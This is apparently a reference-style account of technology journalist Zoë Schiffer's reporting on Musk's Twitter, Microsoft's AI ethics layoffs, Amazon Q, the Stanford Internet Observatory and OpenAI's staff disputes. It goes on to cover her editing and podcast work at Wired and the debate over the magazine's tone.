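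### From magazine story to book

Daily scoops gave readers little sense of what the takeover had been like for employees. Schiffer and Newton attempted a fuller account in a New York magazine cover story written with Alex Heath of The Verge, which also published it. Platformer introduced the story in *Extremely Hardcore*. The print version, *Elon's Birdcage* (Schiffer, Newton and Heath, 2023), opened with a senior engineering director who was delighted that Musk had bought a stake in Twitter. The online title came from Musk's email of November 16, which told employees to commit to being "extremely hardcore" or leave.

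Schiffer, Newton and Heath interviewed more than two dozen current and former employees. Their main character is an engineer they call "Alicia", who tried to explain Twitter's data centers to Musk the day before the deal closed. He interrupted to say he had written computer programs in the 1990s. Two days later, assistants told engineers to print 50 pages of their recent code for him to inspect, and within hours told them to stop and shred it. Amir Shevat, who ran the platform for outside developers and spoke under his own name, described an order to rank the members of every team. Nobody could tell managers what criteria to use, so he thought the lists were useless.

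The article is openly hostile to Musk, who did not respond to repeated requests for comment, but it includes the views of supporters. Ella Irwin, who took over trust and safety after Roth, said that Musk cared about it more than earlier executives had. The reporters also concede that in some ways Musk "was vindicated", because the site kept running with most of its staff gone. This was a significant admission, since they had asked in the subheading of their November 10 edition whether bankruptcy was next.

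Thirteen months later, Schiffer (2024) told the story at book length in *Extremely Hardcore*, this time as sole author. She drew on hundreds of hours of interviews with more than 60 employees and thousands of pages of internal documents and Slack messages, as well as court filings and congressional testimony. The book opens with Musk's anger over Biden's Super Bowl post, covers Donald Trump's ban from Twitter and reinstatement, and ends around the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, when misinformation spread widely on the site.

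Schiffer tells most of the book through employees. One, a machine-learning specialist, committed himself to Musk's new Twitter and felt betrayed. Another, a father, joined Musk's inner circle because he needed health insurance. "I decided I didn't care about Elon," she told Hayden. "But I did really care about my sources." The book therefore includes people a biography of Musk would have left out, and most of its witnesses worked for him and came to regret it.

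In Robinson's *How Elon Musk Wrecked Twitter* (2024), an interview for Current Affairs, Schiffer argued that Twitter was already badly run under its co-founder Jack Dorsey. He showed little interest in revenue, and projects could take two years and never launch. Musk then arrived with what she called a "remarkable lack of curiosity" about what his new employees knew. At Tesla, she said, he could ask engineers to adjust his own car to his taste without affecting other drivers, but when he made similar requests at Twitter, everyone else's feed got worse.

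Schiffer also argues that the takeover shifted power from tech workers back to their bosses. During the pandemic, employees had won concessions on benefits and flexible work, but Musk treated such demands as laziness. She told Hayden that Mark Zuckerberg had credited Musk with making other executives feel free to cut middle managers. She acknowledged that the economy was weak at the time, which may explain more of the layoffs than Musk's example does. She also guessed, speaking to Robinson, that Musk's AI company, xAI, would absorb X and use it to train language models. xAI bought X a year later.

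Quinta Jurecic reviewed the book for The Washington Post on publication day, under a headline about how Musk "broke Twitter". Schiffer's publisher quotes the Post calling her one of the "most indispensable chroniclers" of the chaos at Twitter, and The New York Times praising her "crisp, matter-of-fact style". It also quotes the Financial Times, which wrote that she "single-handedly broke a great deal of news" about Twitter, though this is hard to reconcile with her own statement that she shared every byline. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books and leave out criticism.

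Publishers Weekly's review of *Extremely Hardcore* (2024) was more mixed. It praised the "savvy, punchy, and tart" prose but called the portrait of Musk "unremittingly negative" and predicted that his detractors would enjoy the book. It also repeated the book's figures on hate speech, including a 58 percent rise in homophobic slurs. The magazine story had attributed the same figure to "some estimates" and applied it to the first weeks after the takeover.

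Robinson enjoyed the book but told Schiffer that it didn't dwell much on the wider politics of letting one rich man control a public forum. She agreed that this was the lesson and called the open internet "fragile". Greenhalgh (2024), in *Extremely Hardcore*, gave the book four hearts out of five. He had studied Twitter for much of his early career and followed the events as they happened, yet he found it overwhelming to read about them all in one place.

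### Microsoft, Amazon and Stanford

Schiffer used similar methods to report on other institutions. In March 2023, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team. This responsible AI team worked to find and reduce the harms of AI products. It turned the company's general principles into rules that designers could use, and built a role-playing game to help them imagine what might go wrong.

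The Microsoft team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, but that the team was "evolving" and not going away. On March 6, 2023, he told the remaining members that the team was being eliminated.

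The reporters also obtained the team's memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. The tool needed only an artist's name and a medium to produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft didn't do this before launching the tool in test countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo.

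The article included Microsoft's response to the larger charge, which was that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in its central Office of Responsible AI. It also noted that three groups still worked on the problem. Microsoft may therefore have expanded its overall effort while eliminating this team. But the recording is good evidence that commercial pressure drove the reorganization, because the executive carrying it out said so. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) credited Platformer with the news.

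Schiffer's Amazon story came out in December 2023, three days after the company announced Q, a chatbot for businesses that it had promoted as more secure than ChatGPT. *Amazon's Q has 'severe hallucinations' and leaks confidential data in public preview* (Schiffer, 2023) quoted leaked documents in which employees warned that Q was hallucinating, or presenting false statements as fact, and revealing the locations of data centers, internal discount programs and unreleased features. One employee had marked the incident "sev 2", serious enough to page engineers at night.

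Amazon first said that employees were giving feedback in the usual way and that it had "identified" no security issue as a result. After publication it sent a flat denial, which Platformer added to the article: "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information." The documents show that employees believed there was a leak, but not that any customer received secret information or that Q's output was accurate. Q was prone to hallucinations and could have invented some of it. The headline attributes the claim to employees, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

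In June 2024 Schiffer and Newton reported on the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university lab that studied the abuse of social media. Republicans in Congress had accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* relied on anonymous sources and cited no leaked documents. The lab had a team of eight. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left his position in November, and its research director, Renée DiResta, had just left after Stanford did not renew her contract. Another contract had expired, and the lab had told other staff to look for jobs elsewhere. Three lawsuits by conservative groups had cost Stanford millions of dollars.

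Stanford "strongly disputed" the article in a reply that Platformer added to it. In a separate statement, the Stanford Internet Observatory said that the university had not dismantled it "as a result of outside pressure", but that its founding grants would soon run out. It said that child safety research, a journal and an annual conference would continue, as Platformer had already reported. The two accounts differed more clearly on elections, with Platformer saying the lab would do no more research on them and the lab saying its staff would still study misinformation around the 2024 election.

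Other reporting supports Platformer's account of the staff losses. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) includes an extract from The Washington Post, which found that the lab had lost most of its staff and might close. NPR (2024) quoted a statement that Stamos and DiResta first gave to Platformer, in which they hoped Stanford would support "the remainder" of the team. That wording suggests the lab was much smaller but still existed.

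The cause is less certain, since expiring grants and political attacks could each have led Stanford to this decision. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) records that Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, posted "Free speech wins again!" the day after the story appeared. Matt Taibbi, whose reporting on Twitter's internal files Schiffer had criticized in her book, welcomed the news in *A Rare Win for Free Speech* (2024) but asked whether the win was "illusory".

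## Leading business coverage and co-hosting a podcast at Wired

At Wired, Schiffer mainly directs other people's reporting, though she still publishes her own scoops. In the hiring memo, which Roush reprinted, Katie Drummond wrote that Schiffer would join two colleagues, Tim and Mike, to complete the "newsroom leadership team". Drummond described Schiffer's new subject as the "exploits and foibles" of Silicon Valley's companies and characters.

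### From DOGE to AI

Schiffer started the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, soon became a major story for Wired. Drummond said in WNYC Studios' *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America* that business and politics reporters covered it together, which is why many of the stories have several bylines. She added that people inside federal agencies sent the magazine "a flood of tips". Wired identified young engineers in key DOGE roles and revealed that DOGE staff had direct access to the Treasury's payment systems.

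The New York Times profile that Roush excerpted credited these scoops to the politics team Drummond had created. Drummond herself gave the business desk some of the credit, mentioning Schiffer's book about Twitter. She knew how the magazine had staffed the stories, so her account is probably more accurate, but she didn't say how much of the work was Schiffer's.

To cover AI, Wired first hired Kylie Robison, a specialist from The Verge. Brian Barrett, Wired's executive editor, announced in April 2025 that she would cover what went on inside AI companies and report to Schiffer. In his memo, reprinted in Roush's *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent* (2025), Barrett wrote that Will Knight covered the future of AI, Kate Knibbs covered copyright and Reece Rogers covered consumer uses. Robison would start a newsletter of scoops about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitors xAI and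 Anthropic.

Robison had left by September 30, about five months after she started, to write on her own site, KylieBytes.com. Roush's *Senior correspondent Robison departs Wired* (2025) gives no reason. Reporters can take many of their sources with them when they leave, so her departure was probably a real loss for a desk that had hired her to get exclusive news.

Maxwell Zeff took over much the same beat on November 17. He came from the technology site TechCrunch and had also covered AI policy and content moderation for Gizmodo. In the memo included in Roush's *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter* (2025), Barrett praised him mainly for his scoops.

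The two business hires of 2026 had done longer investigative work. Sophie Kleeman came from Business Insider, where she had helped edit stories on the effects of data centers and on Musk's management of Tesla. She became the desk's second senior editor, working in New York and reporting to Schiffer, according to Roush's *Wired hires editors from Business Insider, Bloomberg* (2026). Kate Taylor, also formerly of Business Insider, had written an exposé of the television producer Dan Schneider that became the basis of a documentary series. She had just finished an MBA, which she took to better understand the companies she covered. Roush reported that Barrett assigned her to cover the future of work and AI's effects on employment. Schiffer had also covered work at The Verge, but mostly in the tech industry, while Taylor's assignment covers every kind of job.

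### Meta's recruitment of OpenAI researchers

In June 2025 Meta was hiring for a new "superintelligence" team, named for AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that Meta's $100 million offers were failing to win over his staff. Bloomberg then reported that four OpenAI researchers had joined Meta. Sternlicht (2025) pointed out in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* that this made Altman's statement at least partly wrong.

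Schiffer obtained a memo that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had sent to staff on Slack. *Memo*, a page on the news aggregator Techmeme, credits the story to her alone. Chen wrote that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people who had offers, and OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or reconsidering what it paid. But he would not keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*.

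Seven other executives added messages to the memo. One wrote that if recruiters made "exploding offers", which expire unless the person accepts quickly, employees should "just tell them to back off".

Altman sounded much calmer in another Slack message that Wired reviewed. He called Meta's behavior "somewhat distasteful" and wrote that it "didn't get their top people and had to go quite far down their list". This is hard to reconcile with Chen's image of a burglary. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI developer, called the departure of the four researchers a "huge loss" in a post that has since disappeared. Chen and Altman were both writing to people they hoped to keep, so neither message is a neutral estimate of the damage. The change in pay policy is better evidence that the offers worried them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* quotes Altman's promise to review pay across the whole research organization,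 "not just for people who Meta happened to target".

Wired also reported that some employees had been working up to 80 hours a week and that OpenAI was pausing most of its operations for a week. Gizmodo called the pause a "strategic retreat" meant to get employees away from recruiters. Adam Goldberg, an OpenAI product manager, said the company had planned the pause and that everyone was stopping at once so nobody would feel left out.

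The memo fits Goldberg's explanation better. In it, one executive warned that Meta knew about the week off and would use it to pressure people into deciding "fast and in isolation". If OpenAI's leaders thought the break made their staff easier to recruit, they probably didn't call it to protect them from recruiters.

Chen also complained that OpenAI itself paid too much attention to regular product releases and to keeping up with competitors. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, the company's "main quest" and the contest with Meta a "side quest". In the Microsoft recording that Schiffer and Newton had obtained two years earlier, an executive explained commercial pressure to employees who objected to it, whereas here the head of research was the one objecting. In the parts that other outlets quoted, he didn't connect his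 complaint to safety, but The Decoder noted that Altman's push for quick commercialization had earlier led some safety researchers to leave for Anthropic.

Meta also hired three researchers who had helped set up OpenAI's Zurich office. OpenAI insiders and Altman said some of Meta's offers exceeded $100 million, but Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that only a small group of senior people were getting very large offers, and that these were "complex compensation deals" rather than cash bonuses.

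### OpenAI's video app

On September 29, 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI was about to release an app for Sora 2, its new model for generating video. Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI readies TikTok-style app, but is exclusive for AI-generated content (report)* attributes the information to documents Wired had reviewed. Both this article and Engadget's *OpenAI will reportedly release a TikTok-like social app alongside Sora 2* credit the magazine without naming a reporter.

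The app had a vertical feed like TikTok's, but every video in it was AI-generated. Clips lasted ten seconds or less, and users could not upload their own footage. Users who verified their identity could let the model put their likeness into videos, including other people's. The app would notify them whenever their likeness was used, even if the video was never posted. OpenAI employees had been using the app for about a week, and some managers worried that it was becoming a distraction.

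Robison had already reported in April, while she was still at The Verge, that OpenAI was building a social network. Wired added a detailed description of a finished product. It also suggested that OpenAI was motivated by uncertainty about TikTok's future in the United States, caused by Trump's repeated extensions of the deadline for its Chinese owner to give up control of the American business.

OpenAI released the app the next day, which confirmed Wired's main claim. The company said it was worried about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation", O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*. Wired's scoop gave readers one day's notice of something OpenAI was going to announce anyway. It was less valuable than the Twitter Blue document of 2022, which revealed warnings that Twitter would never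 have published.

Copyright was a more lasting issue. Wired reported that the app would refuse to make some videos on copyright grounds. The Wall Street Journal reported that rights holders would have to opt out to keep their work from appearing, so a studio that did nothing would have had little protection. The product did not last long. In 2026 the technology newsletter Sources published an article called "Why OpenAI killed Sora", listed in its *Sitemap* (2026).

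### Researchers who fell out with OpenAI

In December 2025, within weeks of joining, Zeff reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. Four sources close to the situation told him that at least two members of the economic research team had left over the issue. The story came from the desk Schiffer leads, and Ben's Bites' *Sources* lists it under Zeff's byline.

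One was Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, responded to these concerns in a Slack message that Wired also saw.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* put the accusation more strongly than Wired had. Becoming "more guarded" could mean delaying a paper, softening it or choosing a safer topic, while "silencing" suggests that OpenAI stopped research from coming out. Cunningham's message is good evidence of why he was unhappy. It would take a specific study that OpenAI held back, and its reasons for doing so, to support the stronger word.

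Cunningham now works at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. His staff page, *Tom Cunningham*, mentions that he co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore willing to let its economists study some subjects. This is consistent with the complaint, since Zeff's sources said the company was hesitant about research on AI's negative effects.

A larger dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the story first, said they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization, according to Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling 'Sensitive Information'*. Wright wrote that the three had "leaked" information. OpenAI told Gizmodo that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company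 procedures", which could describe a much less serious act.

The spokesperson said the company's own investigation had confirmed the violations and accused the three of "breaking the trust essential to our work". Neither OpenAI nor The Wall Street Journal named them.

The case matters for reporters too, because Wired's stories about Chen's memo, the video app and the economists all relied on people who passed on internal messages or documents. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs for allegedly sharing information with outside safety experts has good reason to think talking to Wired would be even riskier.

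### *Uncanny Valley*

Schiffer also works regularly on Wired's podcast *Uncanny Valley*. She was one of its first hosts, with her colleagues Lauren Goode and Michael Calore. In each episode they discussed a news story or a trend in Silicon Valley and explained why it mattered. Podnews' *Uncanny Valley* quotes the magazine's description of the show as an "insider look at the people, power, and influence of Silicon Valley", with subjects ranging from company decisions to the odd habits of chief executives and the spread of generative AI. It lists a respectable average rating of 4.2 from 590 ratings across several podcast apps, though this is little indication of how many people listen.

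Since January 2026 Schiffer has hosted the show with Barrett and Leah Feiger, who edits Wired's politics coverage. The new lineup reflects how closely the magazine now connects technology and government. It also means Schiffer discusses the news each week with the editor she reports to.

### The argument over Wired's tone

Wired's critics say it has become too political and too hostile to the industry it covers. In *If you still don't understand why Wired covers politics*, Karpf names Chris Anderson, a former editor-in-chief, among those who dislike the current magazine, and expects that Louis Rossetto, one of its founders, would hate it. He says venture capitalists "despise it" because they want the technology press to be the future's "optimistic advance team". Karpf is on Drummond's side, and calling the critics "embarrassing" doesn't rebut their criticism.

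Drummond has mostly defended Wired's political coverage. "If you still don't understand why Wired covers politics," she told the Times, "you are either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot." In an interview excerpted in *Wired's Drummond on covering the intersection between tech and politics* (Roush, 2025), she said that nobody can talk to the heads of big technology companies without asking about politics and policy. She argued in *WIRED for the Moment* (Darcy, 2025) that Silicon Valley was now actively shaping American democracy.

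She is right about this. Musk ran a government office while controlling several companies, and a business desk that ignored the office would have missed much of what he was doing. But a magazine can cover politics fairly or unfairly, so her answer doesn't settle the complaint about hostility.

*No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, offers a better defense by contrasting Wired's aim of holding powerful companies and people accountable with technology coverage that reads like advertising. It also reports that the magazine is "remarkably unpopular" with many people in the tech world, including Musk, but more popular than ever with everyone else.

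Popularity is weak evidence of fairness, though, because readers who already distrust technology companies may pay for coverage that agrees with them. Schiffer's coverage of Musk at Platformer raised the same problem. Her story about Chen's memo is harder to call hostile. She let OpenAI's executives describe their situation in their own words, and Chen comes across as worried about his staff and unwilling to favor some of them over others.
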